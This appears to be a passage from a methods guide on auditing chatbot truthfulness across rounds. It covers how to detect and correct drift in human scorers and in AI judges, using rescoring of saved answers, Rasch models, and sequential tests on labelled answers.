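The evidence on whether one trait is enough is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that one factor accounted for most refusals and was 7.4 times as large as the next by the usual measure. On a second set of prompts the ratio was only 3.3, just above the minimum of 3 they had set for treating safety as one trait. Using one of its statistical models, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found two large factors in benchmark results, which explained 41% and 36% of the variance that the tasks shared. Zheng and Yang needed between 8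 and 128 dimensions to predict models' answers well, depending on the benchmark. None of these studies tested truthfulness in particular.

Random variation can make a single trait look like several. In a simulation with only one underlying trait, Zhang and colleagues found that the main factor explained 24% of the variance when each model answered each prompt once and 73% when it answered ten times. Auditors should therefore repeat the prompts before they conclude that truthfulness has several parts. Rewording the prompts also helps separate real improvement on health questions, which should survive a change of wording, from memorised answers, which often do not.

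In a small audit, researchers can avoid much of the statistics by reporting the results for each anchor. They can list by topic which anchors each chatbot began or stopped answering correctly, and recalculate the overall change with each anchor left out in turn. In the example, leaving out one leaked anchor cuts the apparent improvement from 10 points to 5.6, while leaving out a clean one raises it to 11.1. This approach doesn't assume that the anchors measure a single trait, but its conclusion covers only the questions asked. Other researchers can later combine the published answers to retired anchors with results from more models and repeat the tests.

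## Keeping human scoring constant between rounds

Tests of the anchors can miss a change in scoring. If this year's scorers are stricter on every claim, all the anchors seem harder, and the chatbots look less truthful than last year. Auditors can tell stricter scorers from worse answers only if both years' scorers mark some of the same answers.

### Why scorers drift

Staff turnover is the most obvious reason human scoring changes between rounds. Companies that score school essays train large pools of experienced scorers, so a few unusually strict ones hardly affect the results. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that AI evaluation often relies on smaller groups with less training, where a few people can strongly affect the results. The same could happen when journalists score the answers, as they do for the BBC.

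Auditors also change the wording of their categories. If an auditor counted falsehoods with warnings attached as non-responses in one round, then adopted NewsGuard's stricter rule and counted them as false claims in the next, the false-claim rate would rise even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

Scorers can change within a single round too. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) allows for scorers who get better or worse at telling good answers from bad as they work, through learning or fatigue. In the model, a score can also depend on the answer the scorer read just before. If one round's scorers spread 180 answers over two weeks and the next round's finish them in a day, fatigue alone could make the two rounds' scores differ.

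Hindsight can also change how scorers judge an answer, and its effect is harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot says in June that it can find no confirmation of the vaccine withdrawal. While the story is unsettled, a scorer may accept this as a reasonable non-response. By December everyone knows the claim was false, and the same answer can look like a failure to correct it. Better chatbots may also raise scorers' expectations. A scorer who has just read twenty detailed refutations may judge a vague answer more harshly than someone did when most answers were vague. Both effects are plausible but unconfirmed until auditors measure them.

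Drift can be small in a well-run programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a 2019 journal article in which essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests with a range of 432 to 582 points. The summary comes from a company in the scoring business. Scoring is also unlikely to be as stable in an audit that uses a handful of temporary scorers.

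### An unchanged chatbot that seems to get worse

Scorers can make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of real falsehoods that they mark as falsehoods, and *specificity* is the share of all other answers that they correctly leave unmarked. If $p$ is the true false-claim rate, the observed rate is

$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Suppose the true rate is 20% in both rounds. The first round's scorers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The second round's scorers are quicker to mark a falsehood, so their sensitivity is 95% and their specificity 88%. For every 1,000 answers:

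| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Real falsehoods marked as falsehoods (of 200) | 160 | 190 |
| Other answers marked as falsehoods (of 800) | 40 | 96 |
| Observed false-claim rate | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The observed rate rises by 8.6 points, although the chatbot hasn't changed. The first round's rate is correct only by luck, because its scorers missed 40 falsehoods and wrongly marked 40 other answers as falsehoods. The new scorers find more of the real falsehoods, but their total is less accurate. Most answers aren't falsehoods, so a small loss of specificity adds many wrong marks.

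The rate at which two scorers agree, which auditors often report to defend their scoring, would reveal almost nothing in this example. It measures how often scorers disagree but not in which direction. If the scorers' mistakes are unrelated, two first-round scorers agree on 86% of answers and two second-round scorers on 81%. A first-round scorer and a second-round scorer agree on 83%, which lies between the two. When two scorers from the same round disagree, each is equally likely to be the one who marked a falsehood. Across rounds, the second-round scorer alone marks a falsehood in 129 of the 1,000 answers, and the first-round scorer alone does so in 43.

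Scoring can change between rounds even when the scorers within each round agree perfectly. In the earlier example of answers that mention "reports" of a withdrawal, the false-claim rate would rise by 5 points if all the old scorers were lenient and all the new ones strict.

Comparing agreement across rounds with agreement within a round doesn't solve this. For items with two or three score levels, NAEP's target is cross-year agreement within 8 percent of the agreement in the earlier assessment, and the scorers in the example would meet it. They would miss a second NAEP target, a Cohen's kappa (which corrects agreement for chance) above 0.7. But they would also miss it within each round (0.56 and 0.54), so auditors would learn that the scoring was poor, not that it had shifted. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes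 the general point that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy.

### Rescoring old answers

Starting in the first round, auditors should save each answer with its mark, the scorer's name, the exact rules and the evidence about the claim that was available at the time. NAEP keeps a scoring history for each item, and its staff add notes when new types of answer appear, so that later teams know how earlier teams handled them.

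In the next round, the current scorers mark a random sample of the old answers. They shouldn't know the earlier marks, which model wrote an answer or which answers are old, so auditors mix the old answers with the new ones in a single queue. This also means that scorers' fatigue affects old and new answers equally. Blinding is never complete, since a date or an outdated style can reveal that an answer is old.

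To limit hindsight, auditors should give scorers a short file with every answer, containing the evidence available when the chatbot gave it. Scorers may guess an answer's age from its file, but auditors can reduce this problem by including files with new answers as well as old ones, and by telling scorers to judge each answer only against its own file.

Large educational surveys routinely check whether human scoring has stayed constant between rounds. TIMSS, an international survey of maths and science in the fourth and eighth grades, calls this *trend reliability scoring*. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for 2023. Each country's scorers received 200 answers per item from the previous assessment, and everyone who scored the trend questions had to help rescore these answers as part of the main scoring. In the 2019 round,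 current and earlier scorers gave the same score to 97% of fourth-grade maths answers on average, compared with 98% for two scorers in the same round. On the item with the lowest agreement, the average across countries was 87% between rounds and 92% within a round.

Scorers will probably agree less often in an audit of chatbots than on short maths answers, because hedged answers about rumours are harder to classify. NAEP accepts 60% agreement on a complex writing task with six score levels.

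NAEP checks scoring consistency within a year and between years separately. Within a year, according to NAEP, a second scorer marks about 5% of the answers in its large assessments and about 25% in smaller ones. To check consistency between years, current scorers mark answers from an earlier assessment. NAEP's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers from 2012 that scorers marked again in 2020. When NAEP changed its scoring procedures for the 2008 arts assessment, it published no cross-year agreement figures.

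Auditors can also use old answers to prevent drift, as NAEP does when it uses them during training to decide who qualifies as a scorer. The Center for Assessment describes how supervisors can slip answers that experts have already scored into the normal queue, then retrain or replace scorers who disagree with the experts too often. Auditors should keep the answers used for training apart from those used to measure drift, or the scorers will look more consistent than they are.

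### How the choice of old answers can create a false shift

If an auditor rescores 50 answers that the first round marked as falsehoods and 50 that it didn't, the scores will shift even if the scorers are exactly the same. An auditor might choose this split because falsehoods are a minority of answers.

In the example, the first-round scorers marked 50 answers as falsehoods, about 10 of them by mistake. When they score the answers again, they will rarely repeat those mistakes and will miss some of the 40 real falsehoods, so on average they mark 65% of this group. They also mark about 9% of the other 50 answers, including a few real falsehoods that they missed before. The total is about 37 falsehoods out of 100, down from 50, so the auditor would conclude that the scorers had become much more lenient.

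With a random sample, the two effects cancel out. About 20% of the sample comes from the marked group and 80% from the unmarked one, and the expected rate is

$$0.20 \times 65\% + 0.80 \times 8.75\% = 20\%$$

In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) used a large simulation to test how the choice of sample affects the detection of rater drift. The usual paired test produced far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of responses from each score level, but it worked properly when the sample matched the original distribution of scores.

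Auditors may still have good reasons to include extra answers from a rare category, for example to find out what scorers disagree about. They can then weight the groups back to their original shares, as in the equation above. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that reweighting corrects the expected result but not necessarily the usual margins of error. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the rounds within each group. If two first-round scorers marked the same answers, auditors know how often the second scorer repeated the first's "falsehood" mark, and they can check whether the current scorers repeat it equally often. This method kept false alarms to about 2% on average, but it works only if some answers were marked twice in the first round.

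### Estimating the shift and correcting the trend

Let $u$ be the number of rescored answers that only the current scorers mark as falsehoods, $v$ the number that only the earlier scorers marked, and $n$ the size of the random sample. The estimated shift is $(u - v)/n$, and its standard error comes from the formula for anchors gained and lost, with $u$ as the gains and $v$ as the losses. In the example, 200 rescored answers would give about $u = 26$ and $v = 9$, for a shift of 8.5 points with a standard error of 2.9 and a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 14 points. This interval is somewhat too narrow if disagreements cluster on a few claims, so the sample should cover as many claims as possible. An audit with only 180 answers can rescore them all.

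The simplest correction is to apply the current scorers' standard to both rounds. They would mark about 28.5% of the old answers and 28.6% of the new ones as falsehoods, so the rise disappears. Nobody needs to know which marks are right to make this comparison. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found that linking two tests through rescored answers led to about as much error as giving the tests to equivalent groups of people.

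If auditors also want to estimate the true rate, they need the scorers' sensitivity and specificity. Expanding the formula for the observed rate gives

$$q = p \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the two rounds in the example, this works out as

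$$\frac{0.200 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.150}{0.75} = 20\%, \qquad \frac{0.286 + 0.88 - 1}{0.95 + 0.88 - 1} = \frac{0.166}{0.83} = 20\%$$

Each round needs its own sensitivity and specificity values. An auditor who corrected the second round with the first round's values would get 31.5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 28.6%.

A panel of experts can help estimate the scorers' sensitivity and specificity by agreeing on the right mark for a sample of old answers. Comparing the panel's marks with the stored marks shows how accurate the earlier scorers were, and comparing them with the rescoring shows how accurate the current scorers are. Most of the sample should be answers that aren't falsehoods, because the corrected rate depends mainly on specificity. If the auditors estimate the second round's specificity from 100 such answers, its standard error of 3.2 points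 adds about 3.1 points of error to the corrected rate. Estimating sensitivity from 100 real falsehoods adds only about 0.5 points.

The correction assumes that scorers are as accurate on new answers as on old ones. If the new chatbot hedges more, it will produce more borderline answers, and even unchanged scorers will make more mistakes, so the experts should check some new answers too. The experts may also disagree about whether a hedged answer repeats a claim. If so, there may be no true rate to recover, but auditors can still compare the rounds under one team's standard.

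If nobody kept the old answers, correction isn't possible and auditors should qualify the trend. In the example, if they didn't know whether the new scorers resembled the old ones, the true second-round rate could be anywhere from 20% to 31.5%. They could report that the observed rate rose, but not that the chatbot had become less truthful. If only some claims are affected, they can treat those claims as new items, as Donoghue and Sgammato suggest for school tests, or drop them from the comparison.

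### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing two teams is enough when everyone in a team scores in much the same way. If a dozen people each mark a different part of the answers, a chatbot may look worse only because its answers went to strict scorers. The *many-facet Rasch model* extends the Rasch model to deal with this. Suppose the marks run from repeated falsehood through non-response to refutation, and let $P_k$ be the probability that an answer gets mark $k$. Then

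$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of system $n$'s answers, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$, $\rho_j$ is the severity of scorer $j$, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get mark $k$ instead of the one below it. An answer with a 73% chance of getting the higher of two marks from one scorer has a 50% chance from a scorer who is one logit stricter.

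The model can separate these parts only if scorers overlap. Suppose the old team marks only old answers and the new team only new ones. One could then lower the quality of all the new answers by one logit and the severity of all the new scorers by one logit:

$$(\theta_n - 1) - \delta_i - (\rho_j - 1) - \tau_k = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

Worse new answers and stricter new scorers would produce the same scores, so the data can't distinguish between them. Anchor items don't help, because $\delta_i$ is the same under both explanations. Rescoring saved answers does help, because their quality doesn't change between rounds. Someone who scored in both rounds can also connect them, but only if that person's strictness hasn't changed.

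Each scorer can mark only some of the answers, as long as the scorers form a chain in which A shares some answers with B and B shares others with C. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend several scorers per answer, for example three to five, and warn that the estimates become unreliable if one group marks answers that nobody else sees.

They applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained people had given news summaries on seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers. Here $\theta_n$ was the quality of a single summary, and the items were four criteria, including factual accuracy. Even on factual accuracy, two people who rated the same summary gave the same score only 68.5% of the time. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Adjusting for such differences changed the ranking of the AI models more than a similar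 model without rater severity did. The choice of raters can therefore affect which system looks better, though this result doesn't prove that the adjusted ranking is right.

Two other 2026 applications compared people with AI models as scorers. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments on a hate speech scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine were more inclined than the median human to rate comments as hateful. The AI models also agreed well with one another on whether a comment called for violence, but the statistical model's estimates for that question put the response levels in the wrong order, so high agreement didn't mean that the scale was working.

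Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model separately to eight people and 17 AI models who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37. The researchers also treated ratings that remained far from the model's predictions as a sign that a case was hard to judge, and on this measure the correlation was only about 0.1. When they compared just the three human experts with the larger AI models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for hard cases stayed at about 0.1. An auditor who replaced human scorers with AI judges between rounds therefore couldn't rely on one correction for severity, because the gap between the two groups would vary from answer to answer. AI judges can also drift when new versions replace old ones, as Sunkavalli (2026) found in *LLM Judges as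 Raters*.

The standard model has a similar weakness for human scorers, because it gives each of them a single severity. In the worked example, the new scorers are 1.56 logits more inclined than the old ones to mark a real falsehood, but only 0.95 logits more inclined to mark any other answer, so a single severity would be slightly wrong for both kinds of answer. Mignemi and colleagues' version lets severity vary between answers and consistency vary between scorers, but it has many more quantities to estimate. For an audit with two small teams and a few hundred answers, rescoring the old answers and counting the disagreements in each direction is easier to check and usually enough.

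## Checking an AI judge when its version changes

Replacing an AI judge is riskier than replacing one person on a scoring team. If one of six people becomes stricter, about a sixth of the marks change. An AI judge usually scores every answer, so a new version can shift all the marks. A company that hosts a judge can also update it without telling the auditors, just as it can update the chatbots under test.

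AI judges are much easier to check than people. Auditors can run the old and new versions on the same answers as often as they like, and fatigue or memory of earlier marks won't affect the scores. Running the judges is also cheap. Sunkavalli collected 110,571 responses, nearly all of them essay scores, from 12 AI judges for about $460.

### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

The software company Vectara has changed both the judge and the test material of a well-known public leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks language models by how often their summaries of documents contain *hallucinations*, here meaning statements that the document doesn't support. The hallucination rate is related to truthfulness but differs from it, because even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it.

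The judge is a model called HHEM, which scores each summary from 0 to 1. On the current leaderboard, a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the 2024 announcement of a new version, gives an example of how much the judge changed. A summary of a text about the film *Boyhood* named the film's director and writers, whom the text didn't mention. The old version scored the summary 0.98, and the new one scored it 0.26, low enough to count as a hallucination.

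The new judge was right by the leaderboard's own rules, but its results weren't comparable with the old judge's. Vectara started a new leaderboard rather than joining the two series. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still linked to the old rankings on a separate page. Keeping the series apart is a good solution when nobody has measured how far the judge shifted.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer and more technical, and rewrote the prompt. It retested many of the older models and found much higher hallucination rates, which it attributed to the harder articles. Because older models were retested, the rise didn't come only from new models being worse. But the judge may have changed as well, since DEV.co lists the current version as HHEM-2.3. Vectara could separate the judge's effect from that of the articles by having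 the current judge score the saved summaries of the old articles.

Its researchers have also built a different judge, FaithJudge, which uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations. Tamber et al. (2025) say that limitations of existing detection methods motivated it. Improvements like these are a normal part of running a leaderboard, so auditors should expect to replace their judge eventually.

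### Three ways a new version can fail

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested what happens when only the judge changes. Older and newer versions of three judges used the same prompt to score the same 348 machine learning research proposals, which were based on conference submissions. All six models had downloadable weights, so no company could change them during the study.

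They describe a judge's score for a proposal $x$ as

$$\text{score}(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the proposal on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and $w$ is the weight it gives each criterion. The offset $b$ makes the judge more lenient or stricter overall, and the function $g$ turns the result into a score on the scale. A new version can change any of the three.

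| Failure | What changes | What auditors see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | The offset $b$ | Scores shift in one direction, but their order stays the same | Recalibrate |
| Changed order | The weights $w$ | Some answers overtake others | Rescore the old answers, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | The function $g$ becomes nearly flat | Most answers get the same score | Reject the new judge |

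A new judge version that ranks answers differently is harder to correct for than one that shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose a judge rates chatbot answers on accuracy and on how clearly they refute the false claim, and gives both equal weight. One answer gets 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and another gets 4 and 8, so both score 6. If the new version gives accuracy three times as much weight as clarity, the first answer scores 7 and the second 5. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because it would have to turn a 6 into both a 7 and a 5.

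The table below shows Zhang and Yang's results. The shifts are in standard deviations of the scores. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Judge | Average shift | Rank agreement, old with new | Rank agreement, two runs of the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 (old), 0.68 (new) |
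| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 (old), 0.82 (new) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 (old), 0.76 (new) |

The new version of Mistral no longer separated the proposals well by score. It gave 93% of them the same score, so its average is weak evidence of how lenient it is. It still seemed to understand the proposals. It wrote a specific justification for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. But its scores didn't reflect this assessment. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same version used the scale normally on a separate set of 48 code-review tasks. The failure may therefore depend on the task and even on the wording of the prompt, so an auditor can't rely on someone else's check of the same model.

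Gemma's new version ranked the proposals differently, although its average score shifted only slightly. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. An auditor who looked only at the average would have concluded that little had changed. The new version was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, and its scores matched the human reviewers' more closely than the other five models' scores did. Scores from before and after a version change can therefore stop being comparable even when the new version is a better judge.

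Zhang and Yang class Qwen's change as mainly a moved origin. But they also propose a rule that a judge's ordering of proposals has changed if its old and new versions agree less with each other than each agrees with itself on a second run. By that rule, the ordering changed for all three judges, including Qwen. A correction based on 40 or more proposals removed about three-quarters of Qwen's average shift but hardly helped predict how any single proposal's score would change. Recalibration may therefore be good enough for an average over many similar answers, but it is less safe if the next round's chatbots write different kinds of answers.

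Such shifts may occur because the newer judge has more knowledge. To test this, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions hardly changed, but the facts covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had found, so this is weak evidence about a judge of false claims. A newer judge's training data may include fact-checks that the older one's did not, so auditors should give both versions the same written evidence.

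### Stricter or more lenient?

A new version of an AI judge can be stricter or more lenient than the previous one. In a preregistered study, Sunkavalli tested five version changes by having the judges score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five changes shifted the scores by more than chance could explain, some upward and some downward. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points stricter from 4.5 to 4.6.

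Correlation with human scores, a common check of a judge's quality, would have missed the larger of these shifts. Sonnet's correlation was 0.51 before the 133-point drop and 0.53 after it. Correlation measures whether two scorers rank essays similarly, so it stays the same if one scorer subtracts 133 points from every score. Another common check, a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, does react to such shifts and fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Kappa changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same across updates. It is less useful for correcting scores because it doesn't show which way they moved or by how much.

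Guo (2026) reports the largest shifts in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. In November 2026, Guo had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference decided which to accept. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62% a rating on the accepting side of the scale, while Opus 5.5 gave 10% such a rating. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

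Rankings changed much less than verdicts. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. Repeat runs of the same version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94, so the version change also altered the order somewhat. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't make their acceptance rates agree. On the main sample of 24 papers, Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%.

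To find out where the shift came from, Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining text. Replacing the older version's text with the newer version's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points on average. The newer version listed more than twice as many weaknesses per paper, and another AI model found that the papers' text supported 83% of them, compared with 87% of the older version's. So the newer version seems to have become stricter partly by finding more real faults. In a truthfulness audit, a judge that notices more falsehoods would raise the false-claim rate even if the chatbots were no less truthful.

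These are the version changes with a clear shift in the average score. The list leaves out Mistral, whose average was no longer meaningful, and Gemma, whose shift could be due to chance.

| Judge | Task | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Research proposals | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | Research proposals | 0.42 standard deviations more lenient |
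| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Research proposals | 0.73 standard deviations stricter |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | School essays | 45 points more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | School essays | 133 points stricter |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | School essays | 19 points stricter |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | School essays | 125 points more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | School essays | 71 points stricter |
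| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Conference papers | 52 percentage points fewer accepted |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Conference papers | 53 percentage points fewer accepted |

Six of the ten became stricter and four more lenient. The researchers didn't choose the models at random, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often updates make judges stricter, but they do show that a newer judge isn't always stricter. The direction can reverse within one product line, as it did with Sonnet, and the size of the shift depends on the task. Qwen's new version was clearly more lenient on research proposals but showed no detectable shift on code reviews. Not every update causes a big shift. Of the 11 steps between consecutive generations in Guo's main sample, six lowered the acceptance rate by 25 to 71 points, while the other five changed it by no more than 12.

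A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared the verdicts of four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax with human verdicts on four datasets. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a reliable gain after correction for multiple testing, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. None of the MiniMax updates made a significant difference. Even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing.

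Asking the same judge several times shows how consistent it is but doesn't correct its bias. On one dataset, taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

None of these four studies tested whether AI judges can recognise false claims about the news. Deciding whether an answer repeats a specific claim is a narrower task than grading an essay or a paper, especially if the judge gets written evidence, so the shifts may be smaller in a truthfulness audit. But hedged answers still require judgement, and the studies give auditors good reason to measure the shift on their own material.

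### Telling a changed judge from a changed chatbot

When scores fall during continuous monitoring, the chatbot may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of answers. The judge then rescores one of these answers at regular intervals, for example after every fifth new answer. Changes in the chatbot can't affect the fixed answers or their labels, so if the judge's scores move away from the labels, the judge must have changed.

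It is hard to decide when the scores have moved far enough to indicate a change. A common method tests the latest results against the baseline after each new score, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. But this risk adds up over many tests, as it does when auditors test many anchors. When Li ran such a rolling test on simulated streams in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

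Li uses a test that works like a series of fair bets. With scores and labels from 0 to 1, the gap for one rescored answer is

$$g = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human label} + 1}{2}$$

and $q_0$ is the average gap when monitoring began. The test starts with a stake of 1. To detect a stricter judge, it multiplies the stake after each rescored answer by

$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the test sets before it sees the next score. If the judge hasn't changed, $g$ equals $q_0$ on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. Someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm risk of at most 5% over the whole period, no matter how often anyone checks. A second series of bets with the sign reversed looks for a more lenient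 judge, and running several series requires a higher threshold.

Suppose $q_0$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 1, and the judge's scores fall by 0.2, which lowers $g$ to 0.4. Each rescored answer then multiplies the stake by 1.1, so the stake passes 20 after 32 answers. Real scores vary, so detection usually takes longer.

A separate test of the same type watches the chatbot's new answers for a fall in quality. Li combines the two alarms as follows:

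- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the labelled answers raise an alarm, either first or within a set waiting period after the other alarm, the verdict is that the judge has changed.
- If only the new answers raise an alarm, or the labelled answers follow after the waiting period, the verdict is that the chatbot has changed.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, and that alarm may come first.

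Li tested the method by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. With 200 labelled answers, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on a dataset of assistant responses and 50 of 60 on a dataset of summaries. These runs all simulated the same version change, so they don't show that the method would detect other updates. With 50 labelled answers, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. It raised false alarms in only 2 of 60 runs.

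The method never attributed this change to the chatbot, but a more lenient judge raises scores, so it couldn't have triggered an alarm for falling quality. Li therefore also gave the judge a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant responses and in every run on the summaries. Half of these runs also contained a real decline in the chatbot. In those, the method is designed to flag the judge and leave open whether the chatbot has declined until someone recalibrates the judge.

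The labelled answers have to stay correct. If the health ministry really withdraws the measles vaccine, a judge with up-to-date information will start to disagree with the old labels, and the test result will indicate that the judge has changed. The method can also miss a change that affects only one topic, because it pools all topics. Because it tracks the average gap, it could also miss a change in order like Gemma's, where greater strictness on some answers offsets greater leniency on others.

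Auditors who work in monthly or yearly rounds don't need continuous monitoring. They can have the judge rescore the whole labelled set at the start and end of each round, which would reveal most large changes, including one in the middle of a round. Sunkavalli calculated that rescoring 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change would require about 100. Yes-or-no marks carry less information than essay scores, so auditors need roughly 300 answers, about the same as the number of anchors they would need, to detect a 5-point shift if the new judge changes 10% of the marks.

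### Replacing a judge

Auditors should compare the old and new judges while both are available. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in Sunkavalli's study, became inaccessible before the study ended. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem.

The first step is to run both versions of the judge on a random sample of stored answers from earlier rounds and the current one. Both should get the same prompt, settings and dated evidence about each claim. Running each version twice shows how often its verdicts change between runs. Auditors also need to save the judges' full responses and count how many their software couldn't read. Yang and colleagues couldn't fully interpret one of their experiments because the software counted unreadable verdicts as votes for the first answer and didn't record how often this happened.

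A small set of specially chosen answers isn't enough to check a judge's new version. In Zhang and Yang's study, the 48 proposals selected for checking judges made Gemma's shift look larger than it was and GPT-5.5's look smaller. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of the pass-or-fail decisions for those 48 proposals, but on 33% for 220 others.

Next, people label part of the sample without seeing either judge's marks. These labels are needed to tell which version of the judge is more accurate, because comparing the two versions with each other shows only where they disagree. The labeled sample should cover every chatbot and include enough truthful and false answers to estimate each version's sensitivity and specificity.

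The auditors can then classify the failure. Suppose there are 400 stored answers, 200 from each of two chatbots, and the old judge marked 20% of the answers as falsehoods. The table shows three possible replacements for that judge.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Both | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 20% | 20% | 20% | – |
| New judge 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% | Moved origin |
| New judge 2 | 26% | 14% | 20% | Changed order |
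| New judge 3 | 1% | 1% | 1% | Lost resolution |

Before settling on the first diagnosis, auditors should check that the shift is also similar across topics and kinds of answer. The second judge would pass a check of the overall rate, even though it makes one chatbot look almost twice as bad as the other. Auditors need the human labels to assess the third judge, because a rate of 1% would be correct if the answers contained almost no falsehoods.

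Zhang and Yang suggest looking for lost resolution first, then a changed order, then a moved origin. They treat a single score covering more than half of the sample as a warning sign of lost resolution. Truthfulness audits need a different rule, because most answers in a normal round may deserve the same score. A better check is whether the new judge still separates answers that people labelled as falsehoods from the other answers. Zhang and Yang set their thresholds by convention after seeing much of their data, so auditors should treat those thresholds as starting points.

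If only the origin of the judge's scale has moved, auditors can recalibrate. In the opening example, the false-claim rate rose from 20% to 35%. If the 35% came from new judge 1, and that judge would have found 27% in the first round, the comparable rise is 8 points, not 15. In Sunkavalli's data, recalibrating each version of Sonnet on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average, but individual scores remained unreliable. Going by the human scores, the most severe of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After recalibration, it still put 26% on the wrong side of the pass mark, with errors in both directions.

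Recalibrating each version of a judge to select the same share of items doesn't work for measuring trends. Guo found that the two Opus versions agreed much better if each accepted the 30% of papers it ranked highest. A conference with a fixed number of places could use such a rule, but an audit that always counted the worst 30% of answers as falsehoods would report a rate of 30% in every round.

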